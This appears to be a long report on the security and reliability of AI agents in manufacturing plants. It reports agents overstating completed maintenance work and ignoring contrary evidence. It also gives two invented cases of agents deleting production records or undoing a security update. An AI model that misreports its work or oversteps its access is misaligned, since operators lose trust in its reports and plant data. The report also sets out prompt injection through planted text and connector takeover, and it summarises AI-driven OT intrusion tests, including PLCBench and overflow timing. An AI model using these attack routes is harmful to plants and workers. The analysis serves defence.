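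Agents are especially likely to accept wrong values that were once right. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered what 14 models received from their tools. In web searches, the agents repeated 68.0 percent of false answers that were out of date or easy to confuse with the truth, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They repeated only 12.6 percent of answers that had nothing to do with the question. Stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) still repeated the plausible false answers about half the time.

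On questions they had answered correctly without a search, the 14 models switched to the plausible false answer 56.4 percent of the time. Some reasoning traces contained the correct answer, but the agent still gave the user the false one without a warning. In a factory, the model would have no prior knowledge to check a maintenance record against, because its training doesn't cover when a particular pump's bearing was installed.

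This may also explain why the two studies reached different results on prompts. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify tool results reduced the use of false content with all three tools tested. Kraishan added a line asking agents to check each result, but the one pair of models tested with it did not notice faults more often. The studies measured different things, but an instruction to verify can help only if the agent has something to check the result against.

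Missing data causes a related failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents tended to report that they had no answer when a tool refused a request outright, but when a fault left a tool returning partial data, they made up an answer in up to 38 percent of cases. A historian with a two-hour gap in its readings is therefore riskier for an agent than one that is offline.

Agents can still be useful when equipment fails. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant if nobody intervened. Agents built on three small models, with a check on each proposed action, cut the number of stops to between 5 and 8. These agents combined the plant's 22 process alarms with statistical monitoring for departures from normal operation, whereas the kiln agents had no alarm to start from.

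### How agents score on maintenance work

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at IBM, is the best-known test of agents on maintenance data. Its 141 tasks centre on the cooling equipment of data centres, with 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65 percent of the tasks and scoring 77 percent for retrieving the right data. Its completion rate fell to 38 percent when it had to plan all its steps in advance.

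Those models are old, and current ones would probably score higher. The types of error are more informative than the total scores. Two weaker models handled sensor questions fairly well but did poorly on work orders. Granite 3.3 8B completed 15 of 20 sensor tasks but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 12 sensor tasks and 7 work-order tasks. A search through 881 agent runs for new types of failure found 160 cases of poor recovery from errors and 122 in which the agent overstated what it had completed. A maintenance agent that overstates its work could close work orders for jobs it never arranged.

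In one task, an agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use, but the power readings for the preceding days are all zero because the chiller was off. The agent should respond that the data can't support a forecast. Patel and colleagues also found that agents often failed to ask for clarification when they needed it. After the researchers let the specialist agents ask the agent in charge questions, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59 to 66 percent.

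Results on one set of equipment don't predict results on another. Agents completed 26.7 percent of additional tasks about faults in metro-train compressors, but were nearly perfect on a set drawn from a live maintenance application.

By 2026 the benchmark had grown to 467 tasks. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), failures are concentrated in tasks where an agent has to count across documents, combine several sources, or infer relationships between equipment that no record states directly. An agent would need the same skills to catch a false bearing date, because it would have to compare the work order with the spare-parts store, the vibration history and the record of the neighboring pump.

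### When an agent reads its own records

A false entry becomes harder to correct once an agent writes new records based on it. After the shutdown in the bearing example, the agent files a deferral, citing the recent replacement. At the end of the month it writes a summary that lists the pump as low risk. When somebody asks about the pump in spring, the agent retrieves the original entry along with the deferral and the summary, which both agree with it.

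The three entries agree because two of them are copies of the third. Suppose one entry in ten is wrong. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them were wrong would be one in a thousand, but because two are copies, it is still one in ten. The text doesn't distinguish copies from independent entries unless each document gives the source of its facts. The supervisor's approval adds to the problem because a later reader may think it confirms the date, although the supervisor checked only the calculation.

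Agents often persist in an error despite evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of agents on long tasks. In 68 of them, or 72 percent, evidence against the mistaken belief or action appeared before the failure became visible. The agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of those. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on regardless. Retries and new plans never fully corrected the error, typically because the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it.

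An agent may also act on a false written statement instead of a correct sensor reading. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) tested models on people's statements that conflicted with sensor data, which was correct in every test, and reports that numerical readings had almost no influence on the models' decisions. The format of the data seemed to matter more than any general tendency to discount sensors. If this carries over to maintenance, the entry "bearing replaced in October" could outweigh a column of rising vibration values. Software that turns the column into a plain statement, such as "vibration has doubled since November", might give the readings more influence.

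Agents can also create false records without receiving bad input. An agent may send a work order to the maintenance system, receive a timeout even though the system saved the order, and send it again. The plant then has two orders for one job, and closing the duplicate adds a false second repair to the history. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested having the software around the agent check whether the first attempt worked before allowing another. This improved reliability without changing the model.

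### Checking the record against the plant

The most direct defence against drift is a second sensor that doesn't share the first one's faults. Two humidity sensors from the same batch, in the same hot corner of the kiln, may drift together, so a different design in a different place is better. If the two sensors disagree, the plant needs a third sensor or a person with a calibrated instrument to determine which is right. Related measurements can also reveal drift. If the syrup's temperature reading is steady but the tank uses more steam every week for the same output, something has changed, possibly the thermometer.

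Ordinary software should make these comparisons and raise an explicit alarm when they fail. Kraishan's results support this because the alarm turns a mismatch that an agent would have to discover for itself into an error message, which agents seldom miss.

Plausibility limits are a cheaper safeguard. A program can reject a syrup temperature of 700 °C, a replacement date earlier than the pump's installation, or a two-hour inspection that somebody opened and closed within four minutes. These limits miss false values that are believable, such as a bearing age of 2 months. To expose that error, the program has to compare the claimed replacement with the storeroom's records and see whether anyone took a bearing from stock.

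An agent also needs to know what a check covered. In one task in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of health data contained a physical impossibility, and the verification tool tested only whether the times matched. None of the eleven models challenged the impossibility. Some ran the tool, accepted its passing result and reported full confidence. On a maintenance record, the label "date format valid" would be safer than "verified".

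A second language model is a doubtful substitute for fixed checks. In the OperAItor simulation, agents using the small Llama 3.2 3B model had 13 plant stops with no check on their actions, 7 with fixed rules, and 15 with a language model as judge. This result comes from one weak model, and the other three models did better with checking. However, a judge that reads the same false record as the agent has no independent way to detect the error.

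Physical inspection doesn't depend on the record. It takes labour, so a plant has to choose where to use it. The bearing example suggests inspecting when a single entry decides the outcome and an error in it would be expensive. The deferral rested entirely on one date, which a technician could have tested in minutes with a vibration meter, or by reading the serial number if the bearing's housing allowed it.

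The remaining check is to record who or what wrote each entry, when, and on what basis. "Replaced by the night shift, old part returned to store" and "inferred by the agent from the October work order" are different kinds of evidence, and a maintenance system can store them in different fields. The system can also stop an agent from counting its own summaries as evidence and direct it to the original entry. Labels alone have a limited effect. Yang and colleagues found that marking a search result as low-reliability made every tested model less likely to repeat false content, but only partly solved the problem.

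Recording who made each entry won't expose an intruder who uses a real technician's login, since the false entry will carry the technician's name. It does let the plant find every other entry made with that login and work out which repairs and product batches are now in doubt.

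## How an agent's access links office systems to plant controls

An intruder with a technician's stolen login can write false maintenance records. An agent's login may give access to much more, because manufacturers connect one agent to several systems so that it can combine their information. The alarm agent for the syrup tank might read email and work orders on the office network, and sensor histories and operator screens in the plant. Without the agent, an intruder would probably have to break into several of those systems in turn to get from a mailbox to the steam valve.

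An outsider can exploit the access of a plant's own agent by misleading the agent, taking over its login or connector, or reading the information it has collected about the plant. Attackers also use their own AI models to break into networks, and they can do this to a plant that has not installed any AI.

### Misleading the agent

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the case of a compiler, which turns code into a runnable program. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user with no right to change that file told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The computer allowed this because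 the compiler had permission to write there, and it had no way to check on whose behalf the compiler was using that permission.

An agent is easier to confuse because it can treat a sentence planted in a supplier's bulletin as a request. Suppose an office planner asks the agent to summarize a bulletin in which a planted sentence recommends hotter syrup. The planner's account can't change setpoints, but the agent's can, because process engineers use the same agent for tuning. If the agent acts on the sentence, every system between it and the PLC receives a permitted request from a known account. The firewall between office and plant lets the request through because somebody opened that path for the agent.

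The email that switched on veganmosfet's simulated pump followed this route. US consulting firm Booz Allen's article *How Can You Trust Agentic AI* warns that deceptive prompts can work even on an agent that stays within its authorised permissions. An agent that can only issue work orders can also be a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority, because technicians carry out its orders.

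### Taking over the login or the connector

Agents often work at night or between requests, so a connector must be able to log in without a person present. Its login is therefore stored in a file or password store on a server. An intruder who reaches that server from an office computer can copy the login, or can send requests through the connector, which forwards them to the SCADA system as it would the agent's.

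An intruder who controls the connector can send commands without involving the model, so training the model to resist planted instructions doesn't prevent this attack. The intruder can also choose which command to send and when, whereas planted text works only if the agent retrieves it and the model follows it.

The plant's logs will record those commands as the agent's. Staff who find a strange setpoint may then spend the first hours investigating why the model set it, even though the model never ran.

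### Reading what the agent has collected

Many agents answer questions by searching manuals, drawings, work orders and alarm histories that the plant has copied into one place. An intruder with an ordinary office account may be able to read these documents directly or ask the agent about them. The intruder could then learn how the tank's steam supply works, what limits apply to it and which sensor is waiting for repair.

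An intruder who can only read this material still needs a way into the control network to change anything in the plant, perhaps through a contractor's remote connection or the agent's connector. Intruders already look for such material. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, the industrial security company Dragos has found groups copying configuration files and alarm data to learn how to manipulate physical processes. Plant knowledge can also help to mislead an agent. Pasquini and colleagues tailored their false repairs to each target application. Similarly, an intruder who has read the work orders could write a maintenance note with the correct part numbers and in the plant's usual style.

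The plant has to respond differently to each of these intrusions:

| | Misled agent | Stolen login or connector | Copied plant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the attacker fool the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the agent have permission to change something? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does switching off the agent end the threat? | Yes, for new commands | Only if the plant also cancels the login and closes the connector | No, the intruder keeps the copies |

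### Access that nobody set up for AI

A plant can have AI agents outside its official projects without the manager knowing, because engineers install software on their laptops and suppliers add agents to office programs the company already uses. Such an agent runs with the permissions of whoever is logged in. If that person can open the SCADA system from the laptop, an agent that can run commands or operate other programs may be able to as well. A chatbot that only exchanges text in a browser tab can't reach the plant by itself.

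*Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion article in Manufacturing Business Technology, gives two invented examples. In the first, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and the agent deletes large files that look unused. Some of them are archived production records on a shared plant drive, which the engineer had open through a remote session. In the second, a technician loses the connection to an engineering system after a software update, and an agent recommends removing the update. Removing it restores the connection but reopens the security hole that the update had closed.

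Neither story involves an attacker, and the article doesn't include a count of plants with this kind of agent. The mechanism is ordinary, though, because programs on office computers commonly run with their user's permissions.

Standing sessions make this worse. These are connections that stay open after login so that an engineer needn't enter a password for every command. A code sent to the engineer's phone protects the login, but software running under the engineer's account may be able to use the session until it closes. An agent that reads an email containing malicious instructions in the afternoon may find a plant connection still open from that morning.

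Some control rooms share one account across all shifts so that nobody gets locked out in an emergency. If an agent also uses that account, the log records its commands under the same name as the operators' commands, which makes it hard to tell who issued them. The plant also can't cancel the agent's access without cancelling the operators' access.

### Booz Allen's model factory

On 6 October 2026 Booz Allen published laboratory tests of what an attacker's AI can do once it gets near a plant. The test plant had no AI agents of its own to hijack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a manufacturing plant. It had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, on a network divided into zones like a working factory's.

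According to the Greek technology site Infocom, Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them. The operators gave the models the network boundaries and general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or guidance on operational technology (OT). The models needed human approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

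The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In a separate test, a model took only minutes to find the robotic arm, gain administrative control and move it. One model also noticed a protective relay, a device that cuts the power during an electrical fault. It flagged the relay as safety-critical and worked out how an intruder might take control of it.

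The most important result for a plant's own agents came from the SCADA test. One gateway, the software that links operator screens to equipment, held live sessions to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The gateway has to stay logged in to these devices to keep the screens up to date, so whoever controlled it could send commands to all 14. They could also, the model wrote, "make the operator screens lie". The model changed what the control-room screens displayed, after a first attempt that altered the wrong version of the interface, but it did not feed false process readings to an operator at work. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, makes this distinction and treats making the screens lie as something the model inferred it could do.

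A connector that lets a plant's agent write to the SCADA system puts the agent in much the same position as that gateway. The agent can reach every controller that the SCADA system commands, even though the manufacturer may think of the connector as a link to a single program.

Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on the computers delayed some of the models' actions and blocked others. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a motor set to local control did not respond to a remote start. The models often tried another method or route, and they were harder to notice once they used the equipment's normal protocols and trusted network connections. Help Net Security reports that they relied mostly on those protocols and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. The models' advantage was speed, since one run combined work that used to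 take several specialists days.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises the company's services to manufacturers and other operators and cites more than 500 security assessments. In September, Booz Allen (2026) announced a report on autonomous AI attackers and a product to counter them. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* repeats the company's figure, also from its own testing, that its countermeasures cut such attackers' success by more than 95 percent.

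None of this makes the October findings false, and Booz Allen itself calls them preliminary. But the company built the factory and chose the objectives, so eight out of eight isn't a success rate for factories in general. Eurasia Review points out that independent replication would be needed to establish how widely the results apply. The 16-minute figure is also for a model working with an attentive human who approved its exploits. A government laboratory might be a good place to repeat the tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and agents in power systems and other OT.

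### A hardened office network

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the office part of the path separately. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took administrative control of the research part of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so a network that keeps out one generation of models may not keep out the next.

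GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Those times are far longer than 16 minutes, but the two tests had different goals. The institute's models had to defeat hardened Windows systems, and its network did not include a plant. Booz Allen's models faced default passwords and equipment that did little to verify who was sending a command. The gap suggests that an attacker's model may need much more time to get through a well-protected office network than to compromise the machines behind it.

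The institute's test was also easier than a real intrusion in several ways. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to reach. No security team was watching the network, and one might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but said it didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

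### The water utility in Monterrey

In one real attack, the intruder's AI also pointed them towards a plant. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of two commercial AI services. The security company Gambit Security recovered the intruder's materials and asked Dragos to examine those concerning the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these items, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

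The intruder entered the utility's office network in January and used Anthropic's Claude to survey it. The intruder didn't mention industrial equipment in the instructions, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder knew much about it. Claude identified a server that hosted an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the plant's systems and the office. It judged the gateway an important target, read the supplier's documentation, and made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

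Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* credits the utility's decent password practices. Dragos concludes that preventive measures are no longer enough and that plants also need to monitor their control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and a preventive measure worked in Monterrey, but the advice is still reasonable because the next gateway may have a weaker password. Dragos says the AI models contributed no new industrial attack techniques but made operational technology (OT) more visible to someone already inside the office network. This took hours, while manual work takes considerably longer.

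A plant's own agents could help an intruder get through a gateway like this one, although no AI run by the utility played a part in this intrusion. The intruder could not get past the login page, but a connector with a standing session to the same gateway might have offered a way around it.

### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

Some plants leave their controllers exposed to the internet, so attackers can reach them without going through an office network or an agent. In a warning that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and two other federal agencies described an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to write scripts for breaking into poorly protected controllers, and who disguise the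 scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Manufacturing, chemicals, and food and agriculture are among the sectors the attackers target most, and the models listed in the warning include versions that run safety functions.

The agencies don't report that this campaign has damaged any equipment. They assess that the attackers are probably gathering information and developing their tools, using read access to understand a plant so they can change something later. So a manufacturer that finds only read requests in its logs can't conclude that the intruder was harmless.

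A plant's own agents make an intruder harder to spot. The warning signs that the agencies list include traffic outside working hours and connection patterns that look scripted, and a legitimate agent that collects readings overnight produces both. The agencies recommend that plants establish a baseline of normal traffic and investigate departures from it. A plant with agents has to include their traffic in that baseline. Another sign on the list is a configuration change with no matching work order. Checking for this is much less useful if the intruder has the agent's maintenance login, because the intruder could create the work order too.

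The NSA and its partners specifically address plants that rely on outside integrators and service providers, because the owner may not know that these companies have remote access to the controllers. A contractor's laptop can therefore have both an unsanctioned agent and a connection the owner does not know about, and both may be missing from the plant's inventory.

Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the main lesson was to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems, with or without AI. This is plainly right for exposed controllers, but it is harder to apply to an agent that a manufacturer has connected on purpose, because the manufacturer bought the agent for its access to those systems.

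### Know-how as a limit on sabotage

Many controllers are within reach of attackers, yet Waterfall Security Solutions counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. One explanation, which Help Net Security bases on cases reviewed by the security company Kaspersky, is that attackers have lacked knowledge of industrial processes more than access to them. Kaspersky reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026 and called many modern attempts on automation systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

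An intruder at an Israeli food producer changed a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to a refrigeration controller is easy, but the intruder also had to know which change would send liquid into the compressors and that it would destroy them.

The contrasting case is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. According to the security company Darktrace, its developers meant it to raise chlorine levels, flow and pressure. An error in its target check made it delete itself, and the code meant to change the process only added text to a file. The code that spread it through USB drives was complete.

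The two cases are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem. ZionSiphon failed partly because of a programming mistake, which reveals little about what its developers knew of water treatment, and an AI coding assistant might have caught the mistake from the code alone. A lack of know-how also prevents some kinds of harm more than others. Destroying a compressor requires understanding refrigeration, but stopping a production line may require only a stop command. The argument works best as an explanation of why deliberate, expensive damage to machines has been rare. Whether a given command would do damage also depends on the equipment and its protection.

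Attackers can now get some of the knowledge they lack from general-purpose models, as when Claude recognised the gateway in Monterrey. Kaspersky also worries that industrial companies describe their plant problems to public models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the expertise these models accumulate. That would require the provider to train on those conversations and the model to reproduce something useful from them. Neither is certain, and some business contracts prohibit such training.

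### What a document store adds

An intruder needs two kinds of knowledge to break a particular machine. One is general engineering knowledge, such as the fact that liquid refrigerant ruins a compressor. Textbooks and language models both contain this. The other is local knowledge, such as which valve feeds which compressor in the building, how that valve is labeled in the controller, what the normal values are, and which protective device is currently out of service. A model can't have learned these details from public sources unless someone published them.

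An intruder once had to gather knowledge of how a particular factory works from drawings in an office, settings in the controllers, and the memory of a technician who had looked after the line for 20 years. A document store puts much of that knowledge in one place on the office side of the network. The agent makes it easier to use, because the intruder can ask for an explanation instead of reading 4,000 work orders full of unfamiliar abbreviations. The agent will answer as clearly as it would for a new engineer.

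Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about water and power systems and asked them for attack plans. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States did so in 36.2 percent of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 percent. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, and nobody tried them on real equipment. The percentages depend on both the models' skill and the information they received, so Frenos would have to test the same models with and without the plant's documents to measure how much a document store adds.

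The Booz Allen tests are a reason not to overstate the document store's importance. The models received no engineering documents and still found the robotic arm, mapped its protected zones and movement limits, and moved it. However, they had to learn these details from the equipment while inside the plant's network, where each query gives the defenders another chance to notice them. Someone reading a document store can take their time preparing from an office account. Moving an arm in a controlled way also takes less understanding than ruining a batch of syrup without setting off an alarm.

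Errors in the store also offer some protection. An intruder who relies on an outdated drawing may send a command to a valve that the plant removed years ago. This protection is unreliable, because the plant is presumably trying to correct its records, and each correction makes the store more useful to everyone who can read it, including intruders.

The store therefore makes sabotage less dependent on an attacker's own know-how, though nobody has measured by how much. A manufacturer can reduce this risk and still keep the agent by limiting what it can read. A maintenance assistant for the syrup line needs pump histories and spare-part lists, but it probably doesn't need the control program for the steam valve or a list of every protective device currently bypassed. The plant should also treat bulk reading as a security event. If an account normally used to look up one pump a day is suddenly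 used to look up every interlock on the site, somebody should find out who is using it, even though nothing has been changed.

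## From a command to physical damage

An intruder can get a command to a controller, directly or through a misled agent, without causing physical damage. The controller may accept the command, store the new value and return a confirmation while the machinery runs as before. Damage depends on which value changed, how the control logic responds, how fast the physical process changes, and whether anyone intervenes in time.

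### Accepted commands that change nothing

Many of the values a PLC stores have no effect on the equipment. One might count the hours a pump has run, and another might belong to a recipe the plant no longer makes. An intruder who changes the hour counter gets the same confirmation as one who changes the syrup tank's setpoint.

Some values do affect the equipment but last only until the next scan. The syrup tank's PLC recalculates the steam valve's opening on every scan and overwrites the old value. If an intruder writes "fully open", the PLC replaces it a fraction of a second later, before the valve has moved much.

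Feedback can cancel out a lasting change. Suppose a command switches on a small electric heater under the tank and leaves it on. The syrup warms to 71 °C, the PLC closes the steam valve a little, and the temperature returns to 70 °C. The only trace is that the tank uses slightly less steam. But once the steam valve is fully shut, the PLC has no other way to cool the tank, so a heater that could keep the syrup above 70 °C on its own would overheat it.

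Feedback doesn't correct a changed setpoint or a false sensor reading, because the PLC relies on both. Equipment can also fail to respond to a valid command, as a motor set to local control did in one of Booz Allen's tests.

Engineers therefore can't tell from a controller's log of accepted commands alone whether a batch is safe to sell. They also need process measurements from before and after the command, preferably from a sensor the intruder could not have reached.

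### Five minutes to an overflow

Suppose an upright tank of hot cleaning solution stands beside the syrup tank. Its cross-section *A* is 2 square metres, its normal level is 2.0 metres, and it overflows at 3.6 metres. A command opens the inlet so that 0.01 cubic metres more flows in each second than flows out. The level *h* then rises at

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{Q_{in} - Q_{out}}{A} = \frac{0.01}{2} = 0.005 \text{ metres per second}$$

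or 5 millimetres per second. The solution has 1.6 metres to climb, so it reaches the rim after 1.6 ÷ 0.005 = 320 seconds, a little over five minutes.

An operator has only the part of those five minutes that remains after an alarm sounds. If the operator takes 30 seconds to notice the alarm, 60 to work out the cause, and 90 to walk to a hand valve and close it, the level rises by 90 centimetres during those 180 seconds.

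| Alarm set at | Sounds after | Time left before overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 100 s | 220 s |
| 2.7 m | 140 s | 180 s |
| 3.0 m | 200 s | 120 s |
| 3.4 m | 280 s | 40 s |

An alarm set at 3.0 metres sounds a minute too late, even with 60 centimetres to spare. An alarm at 2.1 metres would leave plenty of time, but it might go off several times a day in normal operation, and operators soon stop hurrying to respond to such an alarm. Neither setting helps if the intruder has also falsified the level reading or raised the alarm limit.

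If the solution drains by gravity, the outflow grows with the square root of the level, which can slow the rise or stop it. The calculation above instead assumes a constant difference between inflow and outflow. Suppose the tank normally takes in and lets out 0.02 cubic metres per second, and the command raises the inflow to 0.03. The difference starts at 0.01 but shrinks to about 0.003 when the level reaches the rim, so the tank overflows after about 550 seconds instead of 320. If the command raises the inflow only to 0.025, the level settles at about 3.1 metres and the tank never overflows.

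Some processes leave hours to react, but only if someone is there to notice the problem. In November 2026, attackers changed the temperatures of refrigeration systems in shops across Europe. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that the attack on one Stockholm grocery came at about 2 a.m. and staff noticed it only hours later, when the food had spoiled. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that employees who started at 4 a.m. at a butcher's shop in Athens spotted the problem, and the meat survived even though a technician needed two hours to regain control.

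### AI agents against real controllers

*PLCBench*, published in August 2026, measured how often an AI agent can turn access to a controller into a lasting physical effect. The researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, connected four real commercial PLCs to software that simulated four processes, including the tanks and heaters. The software supplied the sensor values and responded to the controllers' outputs.

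Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, some live readings, and a harmful objective, such as keeping a tank more than 85 percent full. It did not receive the control program or a list of what each stored value did. The agent had 100 actions and one hour. A run counted as a success only if the harmful condition held for 30 continuous seconds. Scoring used fixed rules and records the agent could not reach. Beforehand, the team ran every combination of controller and process for an hour without an agent to make sure the condition did not arise by itself, and used a script to confirm that it was achievable.

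Five models each attempted all 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs. They achieved the sustained effect in 75 runs, or 31.3 percent.

| Stage reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| All runs | 240 |
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Had a change accepted | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held a milder warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
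| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures came at one of two points. In 98 runs the agent never obtained a valid reading, and 96 of these were on two of the four controllers, which had interfaces the agents found hard to use. The agents were unfamiliar with these interfaces, and the problem disappeared when the team ran the processes on a software controller with one common interface. All 60 runs on the software controller changed a relevant value, and 30 of them sustained the effect.

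Agents that could read from a controller could almost always write to it too. In 141 of the 142 runs with a valid reading, the controller accepted at least one change, though in four of those runs the agent changed only values that the process did not use. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so the result is better evidence of the danger of that setting than of how common the setting is.

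In the other 62 failures, the agent changed a relevant value, but the physical process kept the change from having the intended effect. With a single tank, agents sustained the effect in 25 of the 34 runs that got this far. With four linked tanks, they had to overfill one while keeping another about half full, and they did so in 11 of 33. Agents could push a process out of its normal range for a few seconds much more easily than they could keep it in a particular bad state.

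The controllers' protective logic also had gaps. In a heating process, it forced cooling only above 135 °C, but the harmful range began at 130 °C. In the single tank, it started to lower the level at 90 percent, but the harmful range began at 85 percent. When engineers set a limit to prevent the worst outcome, they can leave a range below it where the product is already ruined.

The average success rate was 31.3 percent, but results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. It succeeded at least once in all 16 combinations but on all three attempts in only 9, so even it was not dependable. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, and the best of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 15 of 48. In the 40 runs where GPT-5.5 changed a relevant value, it sustained the effect in 38, so feedback and protective logic rarely stopped it.

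Information about the process also made a large difference. The team repeated 90 runs on the two easier controllers and three of the processes, this time giving the agents extra measurements, the state of the control loops and summaries of recent behaviour. Success after a relevant change rose from 44.2 percent (38 of 86 runs) to 64.0 percent (57 of 89). The extra data helped the agents see what their changes were doing, but did not affect whether they could read from the controller. A historian provides the same kind of information, which is a good reason not to give one login both full access to the historian and permission to write setpoints.

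*PLCBench* does not measure how likely such an attack is. The researchers told the agents to cause harm and gave them a network path to the controller, which an intruder in a real plant would have to find. The simulations were simplified, no operator was watching, and nothing could break. Thirty seconds is also short. In the example, the cleaning solution would rise by 15 centimetres in that time, which would do no harm. However, OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5.5, so the best agents available now would probably have higher rates.

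A plant's own agent already has a connector that handles communication with the controllers, so it doesn't face the obstacle that ended 98 of the runs. It may also have access to the historian. But a misled agent usually doesn't persist toward the harmful goal. The agents in *PLCBench* had up to 100 actions to test a change, watch the result and adjust, while an agent that follows one sentence in a supplier's bulletin may send a single command and go back to its summary. Feedback and control logic are best at absorbing single commands, except those that need no follow-up, such as a new setpoint or a stop.

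### Stopped machines

Physical harm from a bad command takes five main forms: stoppage, spoiled product, damaged equipment, injury, and release into the environment.

On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing temperatures, attackers struck wind and solar farms, heating plants and a manufacturer in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers at least 30 of the farms. The attackers damaged the controllers that connect the farms to the grid operators, so the operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because generation did not depend on these controllers. At a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked malware meant to erase the computers' data.

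The attackers did shut down equipment at a smaller heating plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they spent a week exploring the plant's control network, then stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. This shut down a steam turbine and the equipment that treats the plant's process water. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

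Managers at the plant did not at first realise it had been attacked. They assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours staff were restoring machines that the attackers could still reach. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but also erased their logs. CERT Polska connected the incident to the other attacks only because it knew of them and treated an unexplained failure as a possible attack.

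### Spoiled product

Refrigeration is an easy target because a small change in temperature is enough to spoil goods permanently. The November attacks on European shops followed a larger one in France on the night of 11 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice care au provocat incendii* puts the number of French sites at about 700, including an abattoir and several food-processing cooperatives. The attackers changed the defrosting settings so that the equipment ran too warm, and the lost food was worth tens of millions of euros.

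Poireault (2026) reports in *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* that France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and is seeking international arrest warrants. Iran denies involvement, and nobody has yet attributed the November attacks, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. Neither wave seems to have needed AI. The Korea Times reports that British officials told reporters the French systems were connected directly to the internet with default passwords, and that a director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said of the later attacks that "this wasn't an AI attack".

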